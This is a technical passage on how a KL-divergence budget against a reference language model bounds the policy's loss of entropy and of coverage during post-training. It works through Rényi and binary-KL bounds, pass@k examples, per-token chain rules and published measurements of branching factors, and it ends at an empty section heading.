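One can estimate V by sampling responses from the reference and taking the variance of their log-probabilities, but the sample can miss rare responses that account for most of V. If the reference apologised once in a thousand times instead of once in twenty, V would be about 7. A thousand samples would contain no apology with probability 0.37, and the estimate would then be zero.

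### Straight-line floors on entropy

Computing the whole frontier requires ψ, a sum over every possible response. Any single value of ψ already gives a valid bound, though. In the identity for KL(π‖q_α), the left side is at least zero. Dividing by α − 1 and rearranging gives, for any α above 1,

H(π) ≥ H_α(q) − (α/(α − 1)) × KL(π‖q)

where H_α(q) = −ψ(α)/(α − 1) is the *Rényi entropy* of order α. It equals the ordinary entropy in the limit as α approaches 1 and falls towards the min-entropy as α grows. Shayevitz proves this inequality and shows that some policy reaches equality for each α. We now know which one, since the left side of the identity is zero only at q_α.

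On a plot of entropy against KL, each α gives a straight line that touches the frontier at one point and lies below it elsewhere. The min-entropy bound is the limit of these lines as α → ∞, and has slope −1. In the canned-answer example, H_1.05 is 58.9 nats, so the line for α = 1.05 is 58.9 − 21K. At K = 1, this line gives a lower bound of 37.9 nats on the entropy, while the min-entropy bound gives 2.0. The true minimum is 41.6 nats.

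The line for α = 2 depends on H_2, which can be estimated by sampling. H_2 is minus the logarithm of the sum of q(y)², which is the probability that two independent samples from the reference are identical. For the canned answer that probability is 0.0025, almost all of it from pairs of apologies, so H_2 is 6.0 nats. The bound is then 6.0 − 2K, which at K = 1 guarantees 4.0 nats. This is better than the min-entropy bound but still about a tenth of the true minimum. The lines with α close to 1 are the informative ones at small budgets, but they depend on the long tail of rare responses, which is the hardest part of the distribution to measure.

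### The same minimum in password guessing

The same minimisation arises in information theory, in the study of how hard it is to guess a password. In *Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (Rezaee, Beirami and colleagues, 2017), a user draws a secret string of n characters, each independently from a distribution the attacker knows. The attacker tries the most likely strings first and can make e^(gn) guesses. If g is below the entropy per character, the chance of success shrinks exponentially as n grows, at a rate equal to the KL divergence from the source to the tilted distribution whose entropy is g. This gives the same frontier, with the logarithm of the number of guesses replacing the remaining entropy and the logarithm of one over the chance of success replacing the KL.

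The link is the rule for restricted sets from the previous section. Suppose a policy produces only strings on the attacker's list A, in the same proportions as the source. Its reverse KL is log(1/q(A)), where q(A) is the probability that the secret is on the list, and its entropy is at most the logarithm of the list's length. A list of the most likely strings has the highest probability for its length, and so the lowest KL. The formula for the KL is a standard tool in proofs about data compression. *Tight Exponential Strong Converses for Lossy Source Coding with Side-Information* (2025) applies it to the set of sequences that a code reproduces accurately enough.

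One source in Rezaee and colleagues' experiments has two characters, with probabilities 0.11 and 0.89. A string of 100 such characters has an entropy of 34.7 nats. Squaring the character probabilities and rescaling them (α = 2) lowers the string's entropy to 7.8 nats, at a KL of 7.0 nats. The theory predicts that an attacker with e^7.8, or about 2,460, guesses succeeds with probability roughly e^−7, or about 1 in 1,100. Counting the strings directly gives about 1 in 2,300. A discrepancy of that size is expected because the theorem concerns only the exponential rate for long strings.

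For each α, Beirami and colleagues define a set of strings whose surprisal is close to the cross-entropy CE(q_α,q). For long strings, the set has roughly e^H members, where H is the entropy of the tilted distribution, and its total probability under the original source is roughly e^−KL. They also prove that two sources of this kind rank strings in the same order, at every length, exactly when one is a tilted version of the other with a positive exponent. A policy on the frontier therefore ranks strings in the same order as the reference, but with larger probability ratios between them.

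Exaggeration makes a difference when the model samples, but not when it works down a ranked list. *Mismatched Exponents for Deterministic and Randomised Noise-Guessing Decoding* (Miyamoto, Combes and Yang, 2026) finds the same contrast in correcting transmission errors. A decoder that tries noise patterns in order of likelihood performs equally well for every positive α. If the decoder draws its guesses at random, its performance varies with α, and the best α depends on how much information the code carries.

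Classical work on compression uses the members of this family with exponents between 0 and 1, which flatten a distribution instead of sharpening it. *On the Joint Source-Channel Coding Error Exponent for Discrete Memoryless Systems* uses the exponent at which the flattened distribution's entropy equals a code rate above the source's entropy. Exactly one such exponent exists unless the source is uniform.

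The minimisation holds for any distribution over a finite set, including a language model's distribution over responses up to some maximum length. These papers mostly assume independent characters, which is far from true of text, but only the interpretation in terms of guesses and codes depends on that assumption.

### Why total variation gives almost no guarantee for text

There is a more familiar way to turn a KL into a bound on entropy, and it needs no information about the reference's probabilities. It goes through *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of responses. Call it T. Pinsker's inequality states that KL is at least 2T², so a budget of K keeps T below √(K/2). A second inequality, due to Fannes and Audenaert, limits how far apart two entropies can be:

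|H(q) − H(π)| ≤ T log(d − 1) + h(T)

Here d is the number of possible responses, and h(T) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability T. This entropy is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The problem is that log(d − 1) is very large for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes up to 1,000 of them has about 100,000^1,000 possible responses, so log(d − 1) is about 11,500 nats. Most of those responses are gibberish, but the model gives them all some probability, so they all count toward d.

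With K = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality limits T to 0.07. The entropy could then fall by as much as 814 nats, but a reference with 0.3 nats per token has only 300 nats to lose. Keeping the loss below 30 nats by this argument would require K to be below 0.000014 nats. When K is 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality does not restrict T, because T can never exceed 1.

Chaining the two general inequalities weakens the bound only slightly here. Reeb and Wolf derive the best bound in terms of d and the entropy difference, and show that the chained bound is always weaker. For a loss of 30 nats among 100,000^1,000 responses, however, both come to 0.000014 and differ only in later digits. Some reference with that many responses would therefore allow a policy to lose 30 nats at a KL that small. In the worst case, one response again has a large share of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over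 the others.

In such a case, larger losses require only slightly more KL. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 1/4 and spreads 3/4 over the rest, and the policy swaps these two probabilities. The KL is ½ log 3, or 0.55 nats, for any number of responses. The entropy falls by half of log(d − 1), which is about 5,750 nats in the example above. Reeb and Wolf conclude that no nontrivial lower bound on the KL can be independent of d, because the least KL for any fixed entropy loss shrinks to zero as d grows.

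That worst case is taken over all possible references. Knowing p_max, V or a Rényi entropy for the particular reference a developer is using rules out most of the bad cases, so the earlier bounds can be useful even when log d is thousands of nats.

### Spending an average budget unevenly

The bounds so far apply to a single prompt. The KL on a training chart is normally averaged over many prompts, and so is the penalty in the training objective. The bounds still hold if every term in them is averaged over prompts. For instance, the policy's average entropy is at least the average of log(1/p_max) minus the average KL. But the averaged bounds don't guarantee a minimum entropy for any individual prompt.

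Suppose the average KL is 3 nats. The policy might match the reference exactly on 70% of prompts and collapse completely on the other 30%, with a KL of 10 nats on each. If every prompt had a stock answer with a probability of 1 in 20 under the reference, the policy could collapse completely onto that answer on every prompt with the same average KL.

Since KL can't be negative on any prompt, an average of K means that at most a fraction K/c of prompts can have a KL of c or more. For example, if the average is 3 nats, at most 30% of prompts can have a KL of 10 nats or more. This limits how often the policy can collapse onto responses that are very improbable under the reference. It doesn't stop the policy from collapsing onto an answer that the reference already gives often.

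Spreading the KL evenly across prompts isn't necessarily safer than concentrating it on some of them. Suppose many prompts all resemble the canned-answer example, and the average KL is 1 nat. If the policy is on the frontier at 1 nat for every prompt, it apologises 56% of the time and has 41.6 nats of entropy on each. If it instead collapses completely on a third of the prompts and matches the reference model on the rest, its average entropy is about 58 nats. The second policy looks healthier on a chart of average entropy, although a user with one of the affected prompts will only ever get an apology.

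For a given average KL, using the same α on every prompt gives the lowest possible average entropy, as can be shown by averaging the identity for KL(π‖q_α) over prompts. The KL still varies between prompts. For small budgets, it is about Vε²/2 on each prompt, so it is proportional to that prompt's variance of surprisal, V. If half of the prompts resembled the canned-answer example, with a V of 378, and half resembled the cat names, with a V of 0.33, over 99.9% of the KL and nearly all of the lost entropy would come from the first half. A developer could see this by logging KL and entropy separately for each prompt, but not from the two averages alone.

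## Which of the reference model's outputs can vanish within a KL budget?

The bounds on entropy limit how concentrated a policy can become, but they don't determine which responses it keeps. A policy could lose every correct solution to a problem and keep many different wrong ones.

Coverage is easier to study one set of responses at a time. Let A be any set of responses, such as all the correct solutions to a problem, and let a = q(A) be the total probability the reference model gives it. If the policy's reverse KL from the reference is at most K, how little probability can the policy give A?

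### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

Suppose we ignore everything about a response except whether it belongs to A. The reference then behaves like a biased coin that lands "in A" with probability a, and the policy like a coin that does so with probability s = π(A). The KL between the two coins is the *binary KL*:

kl(s,a) = s log(s/a) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − a))

Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the binary KL is never larger than the KL between the full distributions. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state for a whole family of divergences. It follows that for every set A

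kl(π(A), q(A)) ≤ KL(π‖q) ≤ K

For KL we can also say exactly what the grouping discards. Let B be all the responses outside A, and let a subscript mean a model restricted to that set. Then

KL(π‖q) = kl(s,a) + s KL(π_A‖q_A) + (1 − s) KL(π_B‖q_B)

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this split with the correct responses as A. The last two terms measure how far the policy has changed the relative probabilities inside each group. Both are zero if the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group, so the bound is the best possible for a given a and K.

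### The KL needed to remove a set

A policy that never produces anything in A has s = 0, and the binary KL becomes

kl(0,a) = log(1/(1 − a))

This is the *removal cost* of A. It is Dymetman's rule for restricted sets applied to B, which has reference probability 1 − a.

The minimum KL needed to remove a set of outputs with reference probability a equals K when a = 1 − e^(−K). A policy with a KL budget of K can therefore remove any set whose reference probability is at or below this threshold, but it must leave some probability on any set above it.

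| KL budget K | Reference probability that can vanish |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Even at a KL of 6 nats, the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, a policy could stop producing outputs that account for 99.75% of the reference model's probability.

Removing a small set of outputs takes a KL, in nats, almost equal to the set's probability. Removing Pebble from the cat names (probability 0.125) takes 0.13 nats, and removing an output that appears once in a thousand of the reference model's responses takes 0.001. Adding probability takes much more KL. Raising a set from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.6 nats, about 160 times as much as removing it.

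When a is above the threshold, the lowest probability the policy can give A is the smaller solution s of kl(s, a) = K. For example, if the reference answers in the user's language 99% of the time, a policy with a budget of 1 nat must still do so at least 64% of the time. With 3 nats, the minimum falls to 23%.

Solving that equation takes a computer or some patience, but there is a simple approximation. The entropy of a coin is at most log 2, so kl(s,a) is at least (1 − s) log(1/(1 − a)) − log 2. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use this step in a short proof of Fano's inequality, a standard tool for bounding error rates. Rearranged, it gives

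π(A) ≥ 1 − (K + log 2)/log(1/(1 − a))

For a = 0.99 this guarantees 63% at 1 nat and 20% at 3 nats, only slightly less than the exact minimum.

The binary bound also works for averages over prompts, even if A is a different set for each prompt. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the binary KL between the average probabilities is at most the average KL. So if the reference uses the right language 99% of the time on average, and the average KL is 1 nat, the policy still uses it at least 64% of the time on average. As with entropy, the average guarantees nothing for an individual prompt. If the reference uses the right language 99% of the time on every prompt, the policy can stop using it entirely on 21% of prompts with an average KL of 1 nat.

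### How pass@100 can fall from 63% to zero

A reference model might solve a hard mathematics problem by only one method, which it uses in 1% of its responses. The probability that at least one of 100 sampled responses is correct is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the policy never uses that method but keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses, its reverse KL from the reference is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, and its pass@k is zero for every k.

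Language models normally give every response some positive probability, so a real policy would not reduce the method's probability to exactly zero. If it used the method once in a million responses, its pass@100 would be 0.01%, and the KL would still round to 0.01. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that once training has pushed the probability of a correct kind of response this low, raising the sampling temperature shouldn't bring it back.

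The same calculation works for any number of attempts k. If the reference uses a method with probability 1/k, its pass@k is about 63%, and a policy can remove the method with a KL of about 1/k nats. A KL budget is therefore least effective at preserving solutions that appear only after many samples.

Training can remove a correct method even when the reward favours it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* notes that the ideal policy for the penalised objective would make such a method more common. But widely used algorithms estimate the reward from a small group of sampled responses, and a method with probability 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16. Those groups can't directly reinforce the method, but updates from other responses and prompts can still make it rarer. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, report that a model trained with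 a KL penalty eventually solved fewer of its own training questions than the original model did with the same number of samples.

A related risk is that one correct method crowds out the others while the policy still solves the problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a *strategy* as a group of responses that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always stop the policy from concentrating on one strategy, because a large enough gap in reward outweighs the penalty.

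### Entropy and coverage need separate guarantees

Dropping the correct 1% method hardly changes the entropy. Suppose the correct and incorrect responses each have 300 nats of entropy within their own group. The reference's total entropy is then 300.06 nats, with the extra 0.06 coming from uncertainty about which group a response belongs to. After the policy drops the correct responses, 300 nats remain. If the correct responses had over 5.6 nats less entropy than the incorrect ones, dropping them would raise the total entropy.

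The canned-answer reference apologises 5% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from 10^40 poems. With this reference, too, a policy can lose a lot of entropy while losing little coverage. Here are two policies with a KL of 0.1 nats from it.

| Policy | Entropy lost | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises 17% of the time, otherwise picks from all the poems | 11.0 | Every poem keeps 87% of its probability |
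| Drops a set of poems with total probability 9.5% | 0.6 | Those poems never appear |

An entropy bonus would favour the second policy over the first. That may be right for some purposes, but not if the missing poems were the good ones. The min-entropy and Rényi bounds limit how much entropy a policy can lose, and the binary KL limits how much probability it can remove from a chosen set. High entropy doesn't imply high probability on that set, or vice versa, so a developer who needs both has to check them separately.

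### Why the policy's own samples don't reveal the loss

Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy no longer produces contributes nothing to it. Dropping that response affects the KL only by making the remaining responses slightly more probable. If a policy drops a method that the reference model uses 1% of the time and changes nothing else, every response it produces has a log-ratio of +0.01.

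This problem also occurs with the exact KL, not only with small samples. The set A contributes s log(s/a) to the binary KL. This term is negative whenever the policy produces A less often than the reference does, and it approaches zero as s does. Only the other term penalizes removing A, so the KL can't exceed log(1/(1 − a)) however thoroughly the policy suppresses A, provided the policy keeps the proportions within A and within its complement unchanged.

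Sampling noise makes a small shift in KL very hard to detect. If log-ratios in a real run have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.09 nats, nine times the 0.01-nat shift caused by losing the method. Even a perfect estimate would give only the total KL, so it wouldn't show whether the extra 0.01 nats came from losing the method or from a harmless change in phrasing.

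Sampling from the reference instead makes the loss obvious, because about 10 of 1,000 responses would use the method and the policy's log-probabilities on those 10 would be extremely low. Averaging log(q(y)/π(y)) over all 1,000 responses would estimate the forward KL. Some methods constrain the forward KL during training, but standard training doesn't collect samples from the reference.

### The coverage profile

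Choosing A in advance requires knowing what might go missing. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues avoids this by looking for every response that has become much rarer. With the reference q as the starting distribution, it is

Cov_N(q‖π) = probability, for y drawn from q, that log(q(y)/π(y)) ≥ log N

Forward KL is the mean of this log-ratio, so it is infinite for the policy that dropped the 1% method, even though that policy's coverage profile is only 0.01 at every N above 1.

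Chen and colleagues study pre-training, so their KL runs from the distribution that generated the training data to the model that is learning it. If we put the reference in the place of the data and the policy in the place of the model, their KL becomes the forward KL(q‖π), not the reverse KL that post-training usually penalises. Their bound from KL to coverage carries over in that direction only:

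Cov_N(q‖π) ≤ KL(q‖π)/(log N − 1 + 1/N)

A fixed forward KL limits severe losses more tightly than mild ones because log N is in the denominator. For reverse KL, let A be the set of responses that have become at least N times rarer. If A has reference probability a, the policy gives it at most a/N, so the binary bound requires kl(a/N, a) ≤ K. As N grows, the largest a that satisfies this falls toward the familiar threshold, 1 − e^(−K), but never below it.

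| N | Limit on Cov_N when forward KL is 1 nat | Limit on Cov_N when reverse KL is 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

With a reverse KL of 1 nat, responses that hold 63% of the reference model's probability could become a hundred million times rarer.

The coverage profile is easier to estimate when a reference model replaces the data. Chen and colleagues point out that it usually can't be estimated in pre-training, because nobody knows the true probability of a passage under the process that generated the training corpus. In post-training, a developer can sample from the reference and compute each response's log-probability under both models.

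### What the coverage profile implies for best-of-N

*Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward is pass or fail, its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove two results about best-of-N sampling that hold for any pair of models, including a reference model and a policy.

The first result applies to any reward function with values between 0 and 1, provided that Cov_M(q‖π) is at most ½. If someone takes at least 2M log(1/ε) samples from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, its expected reward is lower than that of a single reference response by at most Cov_M(q‖π) + ε. For example, if Cov_100 is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the best of 922 samples from the policy has an expected reward at most 0.06 below that of one reference response.

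Their second result shows that poor coverage lowers performance on some task. For any N of at least 2, there is a pass-or-fail reward on which best-of-N from the policy scores at least ½ Cov_2N below a single reference response. Under this reward, a response passes exactly when it is at least 2N times rarer under the policy than under the reference. Each policy sample therefore passes with at most 1/(2N) of the reference's probability, so the chance that any of N samples passes is at most half the reference's.

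The comparison is with one response from the reference, which is a low standard on a hard problem. Chen and colleagues handle this with a chain rule. If the starting distribution is correct 10% of the time, a coverage loss of ε can cause a failure rate of up to 10ε on that task. For our 1% method the factor is 100, so a coverage loss of 0.01 allows complete failure. A model can therefore have excellent coverage on average and still lose every useful response to a difficult prompt.

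The graph experiment, in which KL kept improving while coverage could get worse, involved a similar loss of a minority. The models learned to trace a path through a layered graph. On 90% of prompts the correct path followed one rule, on the other 10% it followed the opposite rule, and the model could not distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A model that gave each rule a probability of 50% would have a KL of 0.69 nats from the data, and no correct path would be more than twice as rare as it should be. Changing the probabilities to 90% and 10% would improve the KL to 0.33 nats, but the minority paths would become ten times too rare, and the coverage profile at N = 5 would rise from 0 to 0.1. So even forward KL can improve when a model gives a small group too little probability, as long as that probability isn't zero.

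### Coverage and the length of a response

Chen and colleagues also compared graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, where more layers mean longer responses. The KL remaining at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

The training data explains the difference. On 94% of prompts there was only one valid path, which the models learned quickly. Another 5% required a complicated rule at half of the layers, and the models never learned it. If a model guesses between two nodes at each of those layers, its log-ratio on such a prompt is 2.8 nats with 8 layers and 8.3 nats with 24, so the contribution to the average KL triples. Because those prompts make up only 5% of the data, they can't add more than 0.05 to the coverage profile, however long the paths become.

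Their theorems show a similar contrast. For one simple class of models, any method of choosing a model from n training examples can leave a KL of at least H/(4n), where H is the response length. For the model in a class that best fits the training data, they prove a bound on the coverage profile that does not explicitly depend on length. But they also construct cases in which ordinary stochastic gradient descent, making one pass through the data, has worse coverage on longer responses. They show that rescaling the gradients can remove this dependence on length.

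These learning guarantees don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because it doesn't fit the policy to samples from the reference. The arithmetic behind the graph experiment still applies. A response adds at most its own reference probability to the coverage profile, but its log-ratio is a sum over tokens and can keep growing as the response gets longer.

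## What changes when the output is a long sequence of tokens?

The examples so far have mostly treated a response as one choice from a very large set. A language model makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a row, and entropy and KL both add up over them, but the KL and the loss of entropy can come from different tokens. One unusual choice near the start can account for all of a policy's KL, while most of the entropy loss occurs in the tokens that follow.

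### Adding up entropy and KL along a response

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log(π(y)/q(y)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|y_<t)/q(y_t|y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the *prefix*, meaning everything the model has written before that token. Averaging over the policy's responses gives the *chain rule* for KL:

KL(π‖q) = Σ_t E[KL(π(·|y_<t)‖q(·|y_<t))]

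where E is the average over prefixes that the policy writes. Each term compares two next-token distributions after the same prefix. Entropy follows a rule of the same form:

H(π) = Σ_t E[H(π(·|y_<t))]

A response that has already ended adds nothing to either sum.

In both rules, the prefixes come from the policy. Pre-training uses the other direction of KL, with prefixes from the training text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the corresponding rule, which weights each next-token comparison by how often its context occurs in the training text.

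The policy's entropy at position t can fall below the reference's for two reasons. First, the policy may choose among fewer tokens than the reference would after the same prefix, which adds to the KL. Second, the policy may tend to generate prefixes after which the reference itself has few plausible next tokens. The policy can then have much lower entropy at position t even if it matches the reference exactly there and adds no KL. In that case, any KL comes from the earlier tokens, where the policy made those prefixes more likely.

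### A hundred independent choices

In the first example, the reference model chooses each of 100 tokens independently, picking one token with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Each choice has an entropy of 0.61 nats, so the whole response has 61 nats. The most likely response takes the likelier token every time and has a surprisal of 100 × log(1/0.7), or 36 nats.

Because the tokens are independent, sharpening the whole response with a power distribution is the same as sharpening every token equally. The policies in this table therefore have the lowest possible entropy for their KL.

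| Probability of the likelier token | KL | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 61.1 |
| 0.76 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| 0.80 | 2.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 11.6 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 0 |

The first 0.9 nats of KL remove 6 nats of entropy, compared with the 5.2 nats given by the √(2VK) approximation. After that, each additional nat of KL removes less entropy. Removing half of the entropy takes about 13 nats of KL, and removing all of it takes 36.

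The same KL can remove a smaller share of the entropy when a response of this kind is longer. With 1,000 tokens, the reference has 611 nats of entropy, and a KL of 0.9 can remove only about 17 of them, which is under 3%, compared with 10% for 100 tokens. The surprisal of the most likely response also grows in proportion to length, to 357 nats. If text behaved like this, a KL limit of a few nats would preserve nearly all the entropy of a long response.

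### One opening that decides the rest

Now suppose that the first token largely determines what kind of text follows. With probability 0.02, the reference starts with a particular token, perhaps the first word of a formulaic reply, and then generates 200 tokens with a *branching factor* of 1.2. The branching factor is the exponential of the entropy per token, so 1.2 means that the reference has on average barely more than one real option at each step. After any other first token, it generates 200 tokens, each sampled uniformly from four options, which gives a branching factor of 4.

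The formulaic text has 200 × log 1.2 = 36 nats of entropy, and the ordinary text has 200 × log 4 = 277. Including the choice of opening, the reference's entropy is

0.10 + 0.02 × 36.5 + 0.98 × 277.3 = 272.5 nats

Suppose the policy always chooses the rare opening and then matches the reference's next-token distribution at each of the next 200 positions. Its KL is log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, at the opening and zero at every later position. The total KL is therefore 3.9 nats, but the policy's entropy has fallen from about 273 nats to 36.

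This is the log(1/q(A)) rule for restricted sets, where A is the set of responses that begin with the opening. By the chain rule, all the KL comes from one token, and nearly all the entropy loss comes from the other 200. With 1,000 tokens after the opening, the policy would lose 1,180 nats of entropy, and the KL would still be 3.9.

A policy that chooses the opening only some of the time also loses a lot of entropy. If it chooses the opening 40% of the time, its KL is 0.9 nats, which can be compared with the independent-token case.

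| KL | Entropy lost with independent tokens | Entropy lost with a deciding opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 61 nats (10%) | 91 of 273 nats (33%) |
| 3.9 | 14 of 61 nats (23%) | 236 of 273 nats (87%) |

Sharpening whole responses and sharpening single tokens have opposite effects on this opening. Raising the reference's whole-response probabilities to the power 1.02 increases the opening's probability from 2% to about 70%, because every formulaic reply is far more probable than any one ordinary text. Applying the same exponent to the choice between the opening and all other starts would make the opening slightly rarer, because it is the less likely option at that step.

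A developer could miss the loss of entropy entirely by feeding the policy responses that the reference wrote and recording the policy's next-token entropy at each position. About 98% of those responses have an ordinary start. If training didn't change how the policy continues ordinary starts, its entropy on these responses would match the reference's after the first token, even though the policy never writes an ordinary start itself.

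### Branching factors in real models

Do real models resemble the second example? *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports branching factors for pairs of models, mainly from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Each pair has a *base* model, which has only been pre-trained, and an *aligned* model, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

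They use the definition above, exp(H/N) for a response of N tokens. To estimate it, they sampled 50 responses per prompt. For short responses, they computed the full entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. This takes a lot of compute for long responses, so for those they used the response's surprisal per token under the model that generated it. They averaged these figures over each prompt's responses, took the exponential, and then averaged over prompts.

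A theorem justifies the shortcut for long responses. At each position, the surprisal of the sampled token differs from the entropy of the next-token distribution by an error that averages zero, whatever the prefix. Errors at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and if they are bounded, the variance of their sum grows no faster than the length. The average error per token then shrinks towards zero as the response gets longer. In a check with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the estimate fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens.

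The theorem relates a response's surprisal to the entropy along that same response, which can differ from the average over all responses. In the deciding-opening example, the branching factor calculated from a single long response is near 1.2 or near 4, depending on how the response began. There is a 0.36 probability that a sample of 50 responses from the reference would contain no formulaic replies.

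Across tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories, the aligned models typically had branching factors 2 to 5 times lower than the base models. At the first few positions, the gap could be tenfold, from about 12 to about 1.2. Halving the branching factor lowers entropy by 0.69 nats per token, and dividing it by five lowers entropy by 1.61. Over 200 tokens, these reductions total roughly 140 and 320 nats. In the example with a deciding opening, the branching factor falls from 3.9 to 1.2, a factor of just over 3.

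The branching factor usually declined over a response in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so part of the narrowing does not come from alignment. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model tends to narrow its choices as it conditions on its own text, and that alignment lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

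### Nudging a base model with a few words

A low branching factor in an aligned model has at least two possible explanations. Training could have narrowed the next-token distributions everywhere, as in the example with independent tokens, or it could have steered the model towards openings after which the base model's distributions were already narrow. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it with an experiment called *nudging*.

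The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word before the base model resumed. Most of these words came early in the response. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly on a set of general instructions, and more slowly but still substantially on exam questions.

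The large model's weights never changed in this experiment, so the low-entropy continuations must already have been available in it, as the deciding-opening example requires. But the rule intervenes where the base model's predictions are uncertain, so some of the drop in entropy could come directly from replacing uncertain choices rather than from steering what follows. Most nudges come early, which suggests that steering matters but doesn't show how much of the drop it explains.

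Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens, had the same model write new endings, and report large drops in accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model had committed to a path. But by the chain rule, a sampled prefix with a new ending from the same model is just another sample from that model, so average accuracy shouldn't change unless the prefixes or the sampling settings differed from those in the comparison.

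### Which stage of training narrows the model

The aligned models had been through several stages of training, and KL from a reference is normally measured in only some of them. Yang and colleagues tracked the branching factor through one public training pipeline on a story-writing task. It fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Two kinds of preference training then each lowered it to 2.17: *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An iterative version of DPO preserved some of the variety that the other two lost.

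The first fall is about 0.54 nats per token and the second about 0.08, or roughly 270 and 40 nats over a 500-token story. The usual reference for preference training is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the reference already includes the first, larger loss. A KL penalty during preference training can't reverse that loss, since even a KL of zero would leave the branching factor at 2.35.

Whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO lowers the branching factor more varies between models. In the 7B version of OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released the intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

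Three features of these measurements limit what we can infer from them about KL. The main one is that Yang and colleagues don't report any KL, so we can't tell from their figures whether an aligned model that lost its entropy has a KL of 4 nats or 400. They also don't report the probability of the aligned-style openings under the base model, which would help to settle this.

They also sampled with a cut-off, keeping only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to reach a total probability of 0.9. This would often discard an opening with a probability of 0.02, so the measurement could miss the kind of branch in the example. The cut-off probably affects base models more than aligned ones. When the researchers removed it in a test on science questions, at the same temperature, the base 70B model's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned model's fell only from 77.5% to 75.9%.

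A few stylistic tokens may lead the base model into a narrow range of continuations, but this mechanism is still a hypothesis. The nudging results are consistent with it, but they come from prompting a base model with words from another model, so they don't show that training works the same way.

### Where along a response the divergence falls

Other researchers have measured divergence at each position, which is closer to the per-token terms in the chain rule. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), the aligned model writes a full answer, always taking its most likely token. Each token is then ranked by its probability under the base model given the same prefix. A poor rank shows that training changed the choice at that position. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises earlier work comparing base and chat models token by token, which found that almost all the divergence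 fell on discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while the tokens that carried the content hardly changed.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured the KL between next-token distributions at each position in 100 test samples. The base and aligned models differed most over about the first ten tokens. A linear projection head brought the KL at those positions close to zero, but it captured less of the difference at later positions.

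*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers the comparison nearest to a penalised training run. It compared a DPO model with its reference and found that the KL was highest at the early tokens and fell as the response continued. Its results on reward models suggest a reason. On one dataset, training a reward model on only the first 40% of each response gave an accuracy of 76.35%, against 75.85% with the full text. Training on only the first quarter still gave 69.92%. If the reward depends mostly on early tokens, a policy gains most by changing them.

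Qi and colleagues also describe a hybrid that takes the first t tokens from the trained policy and all later tokens from the reference. Its KL from the reference is exactly the sum of the policy's first t terms in the chain rule, because every later term is zero. With t = 1, the hybrid is the policy from the deciding-opening example. Measuring the hybrid's entropy would show how much entropy an opening removes by itself, since any loss after position t must come from the prefixes.

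Divergence isn't always concentrated in the early tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to handle unsafe requests, and its analysis also averages the KL at each position. On safety prompts, the KL stayed high throughout the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed very low. The developers wanted this result because they consider safety training shallow if it changes only the first few tokens.

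These studies make the example in which the opening tokens decide the answer plausible for ordinary preference training, but none of them shows how much of a model's entropy loss its early tokens cause. An early peak in KL could come from a change of greeting that has no effect on the range of answers that follow.

### Typical responses and the most probable one

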